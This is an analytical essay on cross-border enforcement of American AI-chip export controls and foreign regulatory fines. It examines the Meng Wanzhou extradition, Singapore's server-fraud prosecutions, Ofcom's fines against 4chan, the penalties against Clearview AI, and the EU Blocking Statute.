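The known cases suggest that the US government and American companies are at least as responsible for the leakage as countries that see nothing wrong with the trade. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 89 per cent of the alleged diversion on Epoch AI's list. In the Supermicro case, an American manufacturer supplied the servers, and its employees allegedly took part. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia could inspect the buyer and stop supplying it. The chips in the Operation Gatekeeper case passed through American warehouses. Tighter supervision of sellers might have stopped much of this trade before any foreign government had to help.

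A gap in American law allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and, if the licence requirement really had lapsed, allowed their foreign subsidiaries to buy them. Malaysia would have had no prohibition to enforce in these cases. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these routes, so China's total access to American computing power was larger than the estimate suggests.

Local support matters more after the first sale. When a buyer in Malaysia or India resells a server, it is local officers who can open the crate, question the freight agent and seize the goods. They may have no ground to act if the re-export breaks only American law, as India said of the Shreya shipments. This is changing in parts of South-East Asia, where Singapore has brought fraud charges over server sales and Malaysia now requires permits to re-export American AI chips. The United States can expect very little support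 in China. Beijing denounced the three chip bills in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). China's grey market has dozens of sellers and could not last long if the police wanted to close it.

The 89 per cent figure probably exaggerates the American share, because US prosecutors and reporters find the cases that involve American companies, American records or very large orders. A small dealer who buys used servers in Vietnam and declares them properly in China may never appear on any list of known cases. If Epoch AI's median detection rate is right, three-quarters of the trade is undetected, and nobody can check how closely it resembles the known cases.

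## Extradition and local prosecution

American prosecutors can charge a trader in Shenzhen or Mumbai, but only the local police can arrest him there. The United States can ask the local state to extradite him for trial, or the local state can prosecute him itself. Either way, the local state will normally act only on conduct that its own law treats as a crime. Breaking American sanctions or export controls is often not a crime there, but lying to get around them usually is.

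### Dual criminality

Dual criminality is the requirement that conduct be a crime in both states before one extradites a person to the other. It rests on reciprocity, since a state need not surrender someone for conduct over which it would never request extradition itself.

Courts can apply the dual criminality requirement by checking that each element of the foreign offence has a local counterpart, or by asking whether the essence of the conduct would have been a crime locally, whatever the offence is called. Suppose a foreign state defines bank fraud as deceiving a bank that has federal deposit insurance. A country without such insurance has no matching offence, so comparing elements would block extradition. Under the conduct test, the suspect could still be extradited, because lying to a bank to get a loan is fraud in both places.

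Canada and most other countries use the conduct test, which leaves judges to decide how broadly to describe the essence of what someone did. That choice determined the outcome of the best-known case on the subject.

### A meeting in Hong Kong

Meng Wanzhou was Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder. The facts alleged against her appear in *United States v. Meng* (2020 BCSC 785). Huawei borrowed from HSBC, whose American subsidiary also cleared Huawei's dollar payments. In December 2012 HSBC settled an American case over sanctions breaches, agreeing to pay well over a billion dollars and commit no more violations. Soon afterwards, press reports linked Huawei to Skycom, a company in Iran that had offered to sell American computer equipment there.

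HSBC asked Huawei for an explanation. In August 2013 Meng gave one of the bank's executives a slide presentation in the back room of a Hong Kong restaurant. She said that Skycom was an ordinary business partner and that Huawei had sold its shares in it. The United States alleged that Huawei still controlled Skycom, that Skycom's staff had Huawei badges and email addresses, and that Huawei had financed the company that bought the shares. HSBC's risk committee relied on Meng's assurances when it decided in 2014 to keep Huawei as a client.

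Canadian police arrested Meng in December 2018 at the request of the United States. She was passing through Vancouver on her way from Hong Kong to Mexico, according to Lisa Silver's *Extraditing the Individual in the Meng Wanzhou Decision* (2020). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Admits to Misleading Global Financial Institution* (2021) lists the four American charges as bank fraud, wire fraud and conspiracy to commit each. None was for breaking sanctions. Canada had repealed most of its own Iran sanctions by 2016, so a plain sanctions charge would probably have failed the dual criminality test.

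### What made the lie a fraud

Fraud in Canada requires a dishonest act and a resulting deprivation, which can be a mere risk of loss. Meng built her defence on the point that a lie is not fraud if it puts nobody at risk of loss. "Fraud is a facade," her lead lawyer, Richard Peck, told the court, as The Nation reported. Her lawyers asked the court to imagine that the whole episode had happened in Canada, with an executive misleading a Canadian bank about an Iranian affiliate and the bank continuing to lend. They argued that the lie would not put the bank at risk of loss, because no Canadian law forbade the business.

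The Canadian government's lawyers, who argued the American side, first made their case without relying on the sanctions, saying that Meng had denied HSBC the facts it needed to assess its client. Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes rejected this argument because every real risk in the evidence came from the sanctions, whether a fine or the embarrassment of having a client who broke them.

Holmes accepted their alternative argument. She held that a court applying the conduct test must treat both the conduct and its foreign legal context as if they were in Canada, excluding only the foreign law that defines the crime. Canadian law then determines whether the conduct amounts to fraud. She gave the example of someone in Canada whose lies expose an American bank to penalties under US sanctions. Canadian prosecutors could charge that person with fraud and cite American law to explain the bank's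 risk. She saw no reason to treat extradition hearings differently.

Earlier courts had reasoned similarly. In 1905 a British Columbia judge treated a false oath in California as perjury, although the officer who administered the oath had no authority in Canada. The nearest parallel is the British case of Ian Norris, whom the United States wanted for price-fixing and for obstructing the investigation into it. Price-fixing alone was not a crime in Britain at the time, but obstructing an official investigation was. The House of Lords therefore ruled in 2008 that Britain could extradite Norris for the alleged obstruction but not for the price-fixing.

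Meng's lawyers replied that foreign law had supplied only minor details in the Canadian precedents, but in her case it supplied a core element of the crime, the risk of loss. Holmes answered that those details had not been minor and that the essence of Meng's alleged conduct was lying to a bank. Her answer is not fully convincing, because on her own findings the lie would not have been fraud without the sanctions.

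However, Meng's test would also have protected ordinary swindlers. Holmes cited a man who sold Americans insurance against fraudulent credit-card charges. The buyers did not need it because US law already limited their liability to $50. A court that ignored American law could not have seen why the insurance was worthless.

Silver found the ruling consistent with the purpose of dual criminality, but criticised Holmes for treating the issue as a self-contained statutory question and not weighing Meng's individual rights.

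### The Anderson case

Meng's lawyers also warned that this reasoning could make Canada help enforce laws it finds repugnant. In 1860, the United States sought to extradite John Anderson for murder. He had escaped from slavery in Missouri and killed a man who tried to recapture him. A majority of a Canadian court took Missouri's slave laws into account and found that the requirement was met. Another court freed him only because the warrant was defective, according to National Magazine's *Extradition ruling almost certain to be challenged*.

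Holmes answered that economic sanctions, though not part of Canadian law, did not offend Canadian values in the way slavery did. Holmes also answered that the minister of justice, who makes the final decision subject to review by the courts, must refuse any surrender that would be "unjust or oppressive".

Those safeguards leave many cases unsettled. For example, a customer might lie to an international bank about payments to a dissident group that another state has outlawed, exposing the bank to fines there. On Holmes's reasoning, the lie could be fraud in Canada. Whether the customer is extradited might then depend on how strongly a politician objects to the foreign law.

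### How the case ended

The ruling only allowed the case to continue. Before the court decided whether there was enough evidence to send Meng for trial, she reached an agreement with the Justice Department. On 24 September 2021 she pleaded not guilty but accepted a statement of facts that conceded the main allegations, and Canada let her fly home. According to Fortune's *Huawei executive resolves criminal charges with U.S* (2021), the department would drop the case in December 2022 if she kept to certain conditions. A judge dismissed the charges that month. No appeal court had reviewed Holmes's reasoning.

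Canada suffered serious consequences for arresting Meng Wanzhou at the request of the United States. Young reported in *Huawei's Meng Wanzhou loses bid for freedom* that China called Canada an "accomplice" of the United States. Within days of Meng's arrest, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and it released them only when she went home. A state considering a similar request has to weigh the risk of retaliation as well as the legal merits.

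### Singapore's server cases

Singapore has applied the same logic in its own courts. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) states that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but acts against firms that use fraud to get round them. The investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that a false statement made in Singapore about the servers' final destination would be an offence under Singapore law (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*).

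By mid-November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies:

| Defendants | Alleged conduct | Main charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei, Jenny Lim, Aaron Woon and three Aperia companies | Told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user | Fraud; the three executives also face money-laundering charges |
| Li Ming and Luxuriate Your Life | Told Supermicro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out | Fraud; Li also faces a charge of fraudulent trading |
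| Shi Bingzhe, Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions | Money laundering |

Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) reports that police seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. Wei allegedly used S$38 million in criminal proceeds to buy it.

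Shi, the fifth person charged, appeared in court on 13 November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). EconoTimes reports in *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) that he and his two companies are due back on 4 January 2027. No verdict had been reported for any of the defendants when these articles were published.

If the suppliers were defrauded, their most obvious injury is the risk of trouble with the American authorities, since they were presumably paid in full. HSBC faced the same risk in the Meng case.

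Such a lie can be hard to prove. To show that a buyer misstated the servers' destination, Singapore's police must find out where they went after Malaysia, where the police have no powers. In the Megaspeed investigation they also wanted information from Supermicro, but the ministry says that the company gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI produced little. In February 2026 Singapore concluded that it had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, over the suspected false declarations. American prosecutors have their own case involving Supermicro, which may partly explain their reticence, but the United States still gave little help to a state willing to act on conduct that may have defeated American controls.

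### When evasion requires a lie

The Meng and Singapore cases suggest that a foreign prohibition generally becomes enforceable in a state that doesn't share it when evading it requires a lie, a forged document or a theft that local law already punishes. Nearly every country punishes these acts, so the state that imposed the prohibition doesn't have to persuade anyone that trading with Iran or selling chips to China is wrong.

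The rule fails against a buyer who is open about his plans. Suppose a firm in Singapore tells Dell that it intends to resell servers to a laboratory in Shenzhen. Dell refuses because it must follow American law. The firm then buys used servers from a dealer who asks no questions, and it declares them truthfully to customs. It has deceived nobody, so prosecutors have nothing to charge unless Singapore's own export controls cover the servers. The firm loses its best supplier by being open, but it can still trade in used servers.

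A buyer who means to keep the servers but later changes his mind is also hard to prosecute for fraud. He may have broken a contract, but his statement was true when he made it. The Singapore charge sheets that Reuters quotes in *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro* concern assurances that the servers would go only to authorised users. Prosecutors in such a case need evidence that the buyer already planned to break the assurance when he gave it, such as an earlier order from the real customer.

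Fraud can also be harder to prove when the supplier knows the truth. Shanmugam described fraud as making false statements to induce people to do something they otherwise wouldn't. If a salesman helps a customer invent an end user, the customer can argue that the false statement deceived nobody, although some countries' fraud laws punish a dishonest statement even if nobody believes it.

The charges against Shi and his companies could extend the rule to people who never lied to a supplier. Prosecutors treat the servers as the proceeds of Aperia International's alleged fraud and say that the two companies had reasonable grounds to believe this. If the courts agree, one lie at the first sale could make later purchases criminal for anyone with good reason to suspect it. The dealer's customer in the earlier example would then be at greater risk of prosecution than he appears.

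An enforcing state can also create more occasions for lying by requiring every seller to ask who the final user is. Anyone who wants to hide the answer must then make a false statement. The new American rule on remote access does this for rented chips by making data centres investigate who owns their customers. But dealers outside the enforcing state's reach can decline to ask.

### Foreign policy by the back door

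Critics object that this makes local courts enforce a policy their own legislature never adopted, or even rejected. Canada had repealed most of its sanctions on Iran, yet Meng spent almost three years on bail and under restrictions in Vancouver because of the American ones. Shortly after her arrest, President Trump said he would intervene in the case if that helped him get a trade deal with China. His remark made it harder to present the prosecution as simply protecting a bank.

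Singapore's prosecutions invite similar suspicion. Its government says no country asked for the investigation, but American lawmakers had already called for strict chip licensing for countries that failed to stop shipments to China. According to AsiaOne, a Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 that secure access to advanced technology was in the national interest. Singapore may have decided for itself to prosecute fraud and still have been considering its supply of chips.

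The objection is right about the motive and the source of the harm, but it overlooks the local interest in honest dealing. A bank or manufacturer that operates in many countries has to know which laws its customers are exposing it to, even laws it dislikes. Singapore would also struggle to remain a trading hub if suppliers could not trust what companies there told them. A fair test is whether a state would prosecute the same lie if it were used to evade Chinese export controls instead of American ones. Shanmugam said Singapore's policy applied to all its trading partners. That claim will be more convincing once Singapore has brought a case that the US government dislikes.

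### Political offences and a state's own nationals

Extradition treaties usually allow a state to refuse extradition for political offences. Treason and espionage are the standard examples, and some courts include violence committed as part of an uprising. A trader who breaks sanctions for profit has a weak claim to this protection, even though sanctions are a tool of foreign policy. Many older treaties also excluded tax, customs and currency offences, which could have covered many export-control offences, but newer treaties have largely dropped this exclusion. Prosecutors can avoid most of these arguments by charging fraud.

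Nationality is a much bigger obstacle to extradition. China's extradition law requires the government to refuse any request for a Chinese citizen, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Germany's constitution allows Germany to extradite its citizens only to other EU members or to international courts. Britain, Canada and the United States generally do extradite their own citizens. A state that refuses may have a treaty duty to prosecute the suspect itself, but it can do so only if the conduct is an offence under its own law.

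### Arrest during travel

The laws that protect a suspect from extradition at home don't protect him abroad. China would not have extradited Meng, but she was arrested in Canada, which has an extradition treaty with the United States. If a suspect enters the enforcing state, that state can arrest him without meeting the requirements for extradition, including dual criminality. In 2006 American officers arrested David Carruthers, the British chief executive of the online betting company BetonSports, while he was changing planes in Dallas. The company was listed in London and its business was lawful in Britain, but it took bets from Americans. Carruthers later pleaded guilty and went to prison.

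An arrest abroad doesn't guarantee a trial. Italian police detained Artem Uss, a Russian businessman, at a Milan airport in 2022 at the request of the United States, which accused him of smuggling military technology. An Italian court approved his extradition the following March. He escaped from house arrest the next day and returned to Russia.

Singapore has also taken advantage of a suspect's visit. Alice Huang was not based there, but she was present when American officials inspected Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport for eight months. According to the ministry, none of the six other people under investigation in the Megaspeed case has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. Staying away is a serious burden for the finance chief of a global company, but a minor one for a dealer whose suppliers and customers are all in China.

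## Collecting fines from companies abroad

A regulator can fine a foreign company without arresting anyone, so cross-border rules on data and online content rely heavily on fines. If the company doesn't pay and has no assets in the regulator's country, the regulator needs a court in another country to collect the fine, but courts have refused to collect other countries' penalties for about two centuries.

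### From decision to payment

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act of 2023. The Act requires websites with British users to assess the risk of illegal content and to keep children away from pornography, wherever the site is based. Ofcom's attempt to fine 4chan, an American message board, shows the steps between imposing a fine and collecting it.

Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) quotes the court's account of how the dispute began. 4chan told advertisers that it had over 20 million visitors a month and that more than 7 per cent of its users were British, or roughly 1.4 million people. Ofcom concluded that the Online Safety Act applied and demanded 4chan's assessment of illegal content in April 2025. 4chan did not provide it, and Ofcom fined the company £20,000 that October, plus £100 a day for up to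 60 days. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that Ofcom added further fines in March 2026: £450,000 for the lack of age checks, £50,000 over the risk assessment and £20,000 over the terms of service. The fines total £546,000 if the daily penalty ran for all 60 days.

Before enforcing a foreign decision, a court will usually check that the defendant received proper notice and had a chance to respond. Ofcom sent its notices by email. 4chan objected that this bypassed the treaty under which Britain and the United States help each other with criminal investigations, as Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void* explains. 4chan had evidently read at least one notice, because it replied by invoking the First Amendment's free-speech protections. But a company can receive a document that was not validly served, and the American lawsuit ended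 without a ruling on whether Ofcom's emails were valid service.

The regulator then has to turn the fine into an enforceable debt and find something to seize. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online-safety director to a House of Lords committee, describes the process. If the company has assets in Britain, Ofcom asks a British court for a judgment debt, a court order confirming that the company owes the money, and bailiffs can take its property. If the company has no British assets, Ofcom often needs help from foreign police and private specialists to find people and property to pursue. Some services have deliberately incorporated in places where the company register reveals little.

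A company with no British office may still have British customers or advertisers who owe it money. An English court can, in principle, order them to pay Ofcom instead. If Ofcom can't find any such debtors, it has to ask a court in the company's own country to recognise the British judgment.

### The penal judgment rule

Courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes. If a London court orders a New York company to pay a British supplier, a New York court will usually help the supplier collect. Fines are different. Under the penal judgment rule, courts need not enforce another state's criminal or regulatory penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Ofcom cannot send bailiffs to the United States to collect a fine, and the rule stops it from using American courts to do so.

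The leading American case, *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), concerned a company director who had signed a false statement about the company's capital. New York law made him personally liable for its debts, and a creditor who had won a judgment there tried to collect in Maryland. Maryland's highest court refused to enforce the judgment because it considered the law penal. The US Supreme Court disagreed, holding that whether a law is penal in this sense depends on whether its purpose is to punish an offence against the public or to give a remedy to a private person who has suffered harm. The director's money would go to the creditor, so Maryland had to enforce the judgment.

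An Ofcom fine looks penal by that test, since it punishes the breach of a public duty and the money goes to the British state. Most American states have a statute on foreign money judgments that excludes fines and other penalties. A judge may still enforce such a penalty as a courtesy but is not required to.

Obtaining a civil judgment for the fine may not make it collectable abroad. In an English case from the 1980s, the US government tried to enforce a Florida civil judgment against Inkley, a British man who had fled criminal charges there. The judgment was for the bail money he had promised to pay. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce it because its real purpose was to support a criminal prosecution. British regulators would therefore have little reason to object if American courts refused to enforce their judgments on the same grounds.

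States can agree to set the rule aside. EU members have a scheme for collecting many of one another's fines of €70 or more, which is possible because they broadly trust each other's laws and courts. Britain and the United States have no equivalent for regulatory fines.

A court may also refuse to enforce a foreign judgment if doing so would violate its own fundamental legal principles. This public-policy exception covers private claims too. In *Matusevitch v. Telnikoff* (1995), a US federal court refused to enforce a London libel award of £240,000 over a letter to a newspaper, because the judgment was incompatible with the First Amendment.

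A legislature could avoid the penal judgment rule by letting injured people sue for damages, which foreign courts are more willing to enforce than fines. The public-policy exception could still apply, because it depends on what the legislature's law forbids.

### What the court decided in 4chan v. Ofcom

In August 2025, before Ofcom had started collecting fines from 4chan, the American forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms asked a federal court in Washington to stop Ofcom from applying the Act to them. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. He held that Ofcom is enough of a British government body to be covered by the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which protects foreign governments and their agencies from most lawsuits in American courts. The forums relied on an exception for commercial activity, but Contreras rejected this because Ofcom was regulating them, which private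 businesses don't do.

He took no view on whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights and did not decide whether it could collect its fines in the United States. But he said that, because the forums claimed to have no presence abroad, Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to enforce any judgment, and the forums could defend themselves there. He added that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and are not necessarily required to enforce penal ones. These remarks were *obiter dicta*, meaning that they were not needed for the result and do not bind later courts.

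In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, 4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), treats these remarks as a preliminary verdict against Ofcom. He writes as an advocate whose clients had just lost their lawsuit, and he reads too much into the constitutional remark. Contreras said only what would follow if the forums' arguments were correct. Byrne's argument about penal judgments is stronger, because that rule is old and does not depend on the First Amendment, although by his own account neither side had argued the point.

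Byrne also quotes Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, telling MPs on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom might at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. Her statement falls short of the defeat described in his title, but it is a realistic view of Ofcom's chances. Byrne had replied with an AI-generated hamster when Ofcom renewed its demand for £520,000 in July, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

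4chan cannot currently sue Ofcom in the United States because Ofcom has immunity, though bills in Congress would remove that immunity. Ofcom would probably lose if it sued 4chan there. The fines can therefore stay unpaid indefinitely without either side having to prove that it is right about free speech.

### Clearview AI

Data-protection regulators have had the same trouble with Clearview AI, an American company that copies pictures of faces from the public internet. Police and security agencies pay to upload a photograph and search for similar faces among tens of billions of images. Regulators in five European countries have fined it for using their residents' data unlawfully:

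| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20m |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.6m (about €9m) |
| Greece | 2022 | €20m |
| France | 2022–23 | €20m, plus €5.2m for ignoring the order that came with it |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5m |

The four EU countries fined Clearview a total of almost €96 million, which it has not paid. It says it has no office or customers in the EU, which leaves the regulators with little to seize.

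Clearview has been fighting its British fine in the courts since 2022. The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) records that the company had no corporate presence in Britain when the Information Commissioner, the data-protection regulator, fined it in May 2022. British clients had run 721 searches while trying the service in 2019 and 2020, but at the time of the fine Clearview's customers were in the United States and countries such as Panama, Brazil and Mexico. Clearview argued that regulating a company that helps foreign governments catch criminals would interfere with those governments' own functions. In October 2023 a lower tribunal ruled that the commissioner had no jurisdiction over such work.

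Two years later the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. It held that data-protection law does not exempt a private company just because its clients are foreign police forces. The law covers foreign companies whose data processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, and the tribunal read this broadly. Monitoring can include automatically collecting and sorting images for possible later use, even if no human is watching. The law also covers Clearview's processing because it relates to monitoring by its clients.

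The commissioner won on jurisdiction, but the ruling did not produce any money. The tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law. Clearview then took the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened in the case, maintains that serving foreign police does not exempt Clearview, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*.

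Even if the commissioner wins at every stage, collecting the fine would still require finding assets, probably in the United States, and persuading an American court to disregard the penal judgment rule.

Clearview may be fighting less because of the fine than because of the accompanying order to delete data. According to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), the company argues that having to delete data could end its business. It would struggle to find the British faces, since it estimated that only about 2 per cent of its images in January 2022 had location data. But British officials could not inspect its American servers to check that it had deleted anything.

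US courts have had more success with Clearview. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement of privacy claims that gave people in the database a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million, because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment. This suggests that even a court able to reach all of Clearview's assets might have difficulty collecting the European fines in full.

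### Reaching the directors

Some authorities and campaigners have considered or sought action against the people who run such companies. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine against Clearview in September 2024, it said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The Online Safety Act makes it a crime to ignore Ofcom's demands for information. According to 4chan's complaint, Ofcom's notice mentioned arrest and up to two years in prison.

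Making directors personally liable does not remove the obstacles to enforcement in their own country. An American court has no more duty to collect a foreign fine from a director than from a company, and dual criminality would probably block extradition for ignoring Ofcom, because no American law requires anyone to respond to Ofcom. But a director may own property abroad or want to visit Europe, where the authorities could arrest him, as American officers arrested BetonSports' chief executive in Dallas. That is a severe threat to make against someone who is obeying the law where he lives, and if regulators use it for minor paperwork offences, they will strengthen the case for local governments to resist.

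### Ofcom's collection record

Griffiths told the Lords committee that by 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines, worth more than £7 million in total, on 11 providers. Two of the providers had paid, and Ofcom had received £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the total. Those two owed an average of £67,500, while the other nine owed an average of more than £760,000.

The figures make collection look a little worse than it is, because some of the fines were new. Ofcom fined a pornography provider £730,000, about a tenth of the total, on 4 September (Ofcom, 2026), and even a company that intends to pay may not do so in the first month.

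They also provide very little evidence about large companies, because Ofcom began with small services that posed particular risks to British users. Nearly all of these services were based overseas. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, and to have British assets that Ofcom can pursue if they don't. His forecast is reasonable, but his letter gives no example of a large firm paying an Online Safety Act fine.

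Large firms have gone to court in Britain, where they have too much business to answer Ofcom with mockery. Meta is contesting Ofcom's use of worldwide revenue to set maximum penalties, as Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula* reports. Meta, X and TikTok also challenged Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

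Local assets do not guarantee quick payment. Ireland's data-protection regulator, which supervises many of the largest American technology companies in Europe, has fined them billions of euros but collected only a small fraction, mostly because of appeals. But when those appeals end, the companies will still have Irish subsidiaries with money in the bank. The European Commission requires companies that appeal competition fines to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

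### Changing conduct without paying

*Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) reports that supporters of the Act complain that its enforcement looks strong but achieves little. The unpaid fines seem to confirm this, but Ofcom mainly aims to change what websites do, and it has been more successful at that than at collecting fines.

*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) cites a report that Dawes told MPs four of the fined sites had blocked British visitors and three were running unchanged. If each site belongs to a different provider, about four-fifths of the fined providers had not paid, but only about a quarter were operating as before. The pornography provider that Ofcom fined in September had introduced age checks. Byrne says Ofcom has sent orders to some 200 American platforms and only four refused, all of them his clients. Open defiance therefore appears to be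 rare, although Byrne may not know what the other platforms did, and a platform can ignore an order without saying so.

In a similar, older case, a Paris court ordered Yahoo in 2000 to block French users from auctions of Nazi memorabilia or pay 100,000 francs for each day it failed to do so. Yahoo asked an American court to declare the order unenforceable, and the lawsuit ended in 2006 without a final ruling on free speech. The French groups that had sought the order never collected the penalty. But Yahoo had banned most such items from its auctions in early 2001, though it denied that the order was the reason.

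A provider can sensibly comply with the rules but refuse to pay a fine. Adding age checks lets it keep its British visitors, but paying a fine for past conduct gains it nothing if Ofcom cannot collect. Ofcom also cannot ask a court to block a site solely because a fine is unpaid, so a provider that adds age checks or leaves Britain can refuse to pay without being blocked for it.

### Leaving the market and site blocking

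A site leaves a national market by geo-blocking, which means checking each visitor's network address and turning away those who appear to be in that country. This costs little for a site with few British users, and it ends the breach. British users lose the whole service, including its lawful parts. Many of them, including children, can get it back with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be somewhere else.

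If a site neither complies nor leaves, Ofcom can ask a court for what the Act calls business disruption measures. The court can order companies that support the site, such as payment services and advertising networks, to stop dealing with it in Britain. It can also order internet providers and app stores to block access. These orders bind companies that operate in Britain, so Ofcom does not need a foreign court's help. Even Byrne accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block 4chan, though he calls it censorship of the British people.

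Griffiths describes several limits on these orders. Ofcom must show that the breach is continuing, and even a temporary order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. A blocked site can reappear at a new address, and it is unclear when Ofcom can extend an order to such copies without returning to court. He suggests that Parliament consider easing these rules, allowing orders for non-payment alone, and allowing them against sites that have withdrawn but could easily return. The last change could discourage sites from withdrawing, since a court might block them anyway.

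Blocking can also cut off unrelated websites, because many sites share a network address and an internet provider that blocks the address may block them all. In October 2024, Italy's anti-piracy system blocked part of Google Drive, a file-storage service used by millions, for several hours. More precise methods block fewer unrelated sites but are often easier to evade.

The cost of a block to a site depends on how much it earns from British visitors. Suppose a site earns £1 million a year, £70,000 of it from British visitors. Age checks would cost £15,000 a year and drive away half of those visitors, so complying would cost £50,000 a year in total. If the site cares only about money and expects no other penalty, it will comply only if it thinks a block is more than 71 per cent likely. A large platform that earns billions in Britain would pay for age checks to avoid a much smaller risk.

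The same arithmetic limits what Ofcom could gain by blocking sites that don't pay. If the site in this example owed as much as 4chan does, its British revenue would take almost eight years to cover the fine, and it would do better to leave the British market. Ofcom would collect mainly from services whose British business is worth more than they owe.

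## Laws that forbid compliance with foreign rules

When an American court declines to collect a British fine, the website's operator can still choose to obey Ofcom. A blocking law restricts that choice, usually by penalizing compliance. A firm that does business in both countries may then be unable to obey both countries' laws.

### A penalty for obeying

In the compliance condition, a blocking law adds a cost to the right-hand side. If b is the chance that the local state punishes a firm for obeying the foreign rule, and B is the size of that penalty, the firm complies when

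d·c·F + e·M + S + L ≥ G + b·B

The hypothetical firm from the earlier example could gain $10 million from a forbidden sale but expected to lose $21 million if it went ahead, so it complied. Suppose the local state now threatens a $40 million penalty for obeying the foreign rule, and the firm puts the chance of suffering it at 30 per cent. The expected local penalty is 0.3 × $40 million, or $12 million. Adding the $10 million gain it would forgo, the firm now expects complying to cost $22 million. That is more than the $21 million it expects to lose by selling, so it makes the sale.

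| Firm's choice | Cost under the foreign rule alone | Cost under both laws |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the foreign rule | $10m in lost gain | $10m + $12m = $22m |
| Break the foreign rule | $1m + $20m = $21m | $21m |
| Cheaper course | Obey | Break |

The blocking law only narrowly outweighs the foreign rule here. The firm would go back to obeying the foreign rule if the enforcing state raised the chance of exclusion from 10 to 10.5 per cent, or if the firm could disguise its reason for refusing the sale well enough to reduce the chance of a local penalty to 27.5 per cent.

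The firm's cheaper option costs $10 million when only the foreign rule applies and $21 million when both laws apply.

### The EU Blocking Statute

The EU adopted Regulation 2271/96, known as the Blocking Statute, in November 1996, after the US Congress passed laws that penalised foreigners for certain business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute's annex lists the foreign laws it blocks. The original annex listed only American laws, and the EU added the restored US sanctions on Iran in August 2018.

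Article 5, the central ban, forbids people and companies covered by the statute from complying with a listed law, whether by acting or by deliberately failing to act, and whether directly or through a subsidiary or go-between. The statute applies to a company incorporated in the EU even if its parent is American, but not to a branch of an American company. Other articles stop European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on the listed laws, and let a company that suffers loss from those laws sue whoever caused the loss. Companies must also tell the European Commission within 30 days if a listed law affects their interests.

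A firm can ask the Commission for permission to comply. It must show that defying the foreign law would seriously damage its own interests or those of the Union.

Member states set the penalties, which vary widely. Germany's maximum fine is €500,000.

### Bank Melli against Telekom Deutschland

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, first interpreted the ban in December 2021, in a dispute between Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank, and Telekom Deutschland. The bank's Hamburg branch depended on Telekom for phone and internet service. The United States put the bank on its sanctions list on 5 November 2018. Eleven days later Telekom cancelled the bank's contracts with immediate effect, and it sent the same notice to at least four other companies in Germany with Iranian links. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

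After a German court made Telekom keep the lines open for the normal notice period, Telekom gave ordinary notice without stating a reason, which German law allows. The bank argued that the real reason was the American sanctions, and the Hamburg appeal court asked the Court of Justice what the Blocking Statute required.

The Court held that the ban applies even if no American official has ordered the firm to comply. A firm that cuts off a customer out of general fear of the sanctions can therefore break the statute. The Court also held that a firm may end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the firm was complying with a listed law, it must prove that it had another motive. The Court put the burden on the firm because a customer would struggle to prove what happened inside it.

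Even if the firm fails to prove this, the cancellation may stand. Before declaring it void, a national court must weigh the statute's purpose against the economic loss the firm would suffer if it had to keep the customer. The court should also consider whether the firm asked the Commission for permission, which Telekom had not done.

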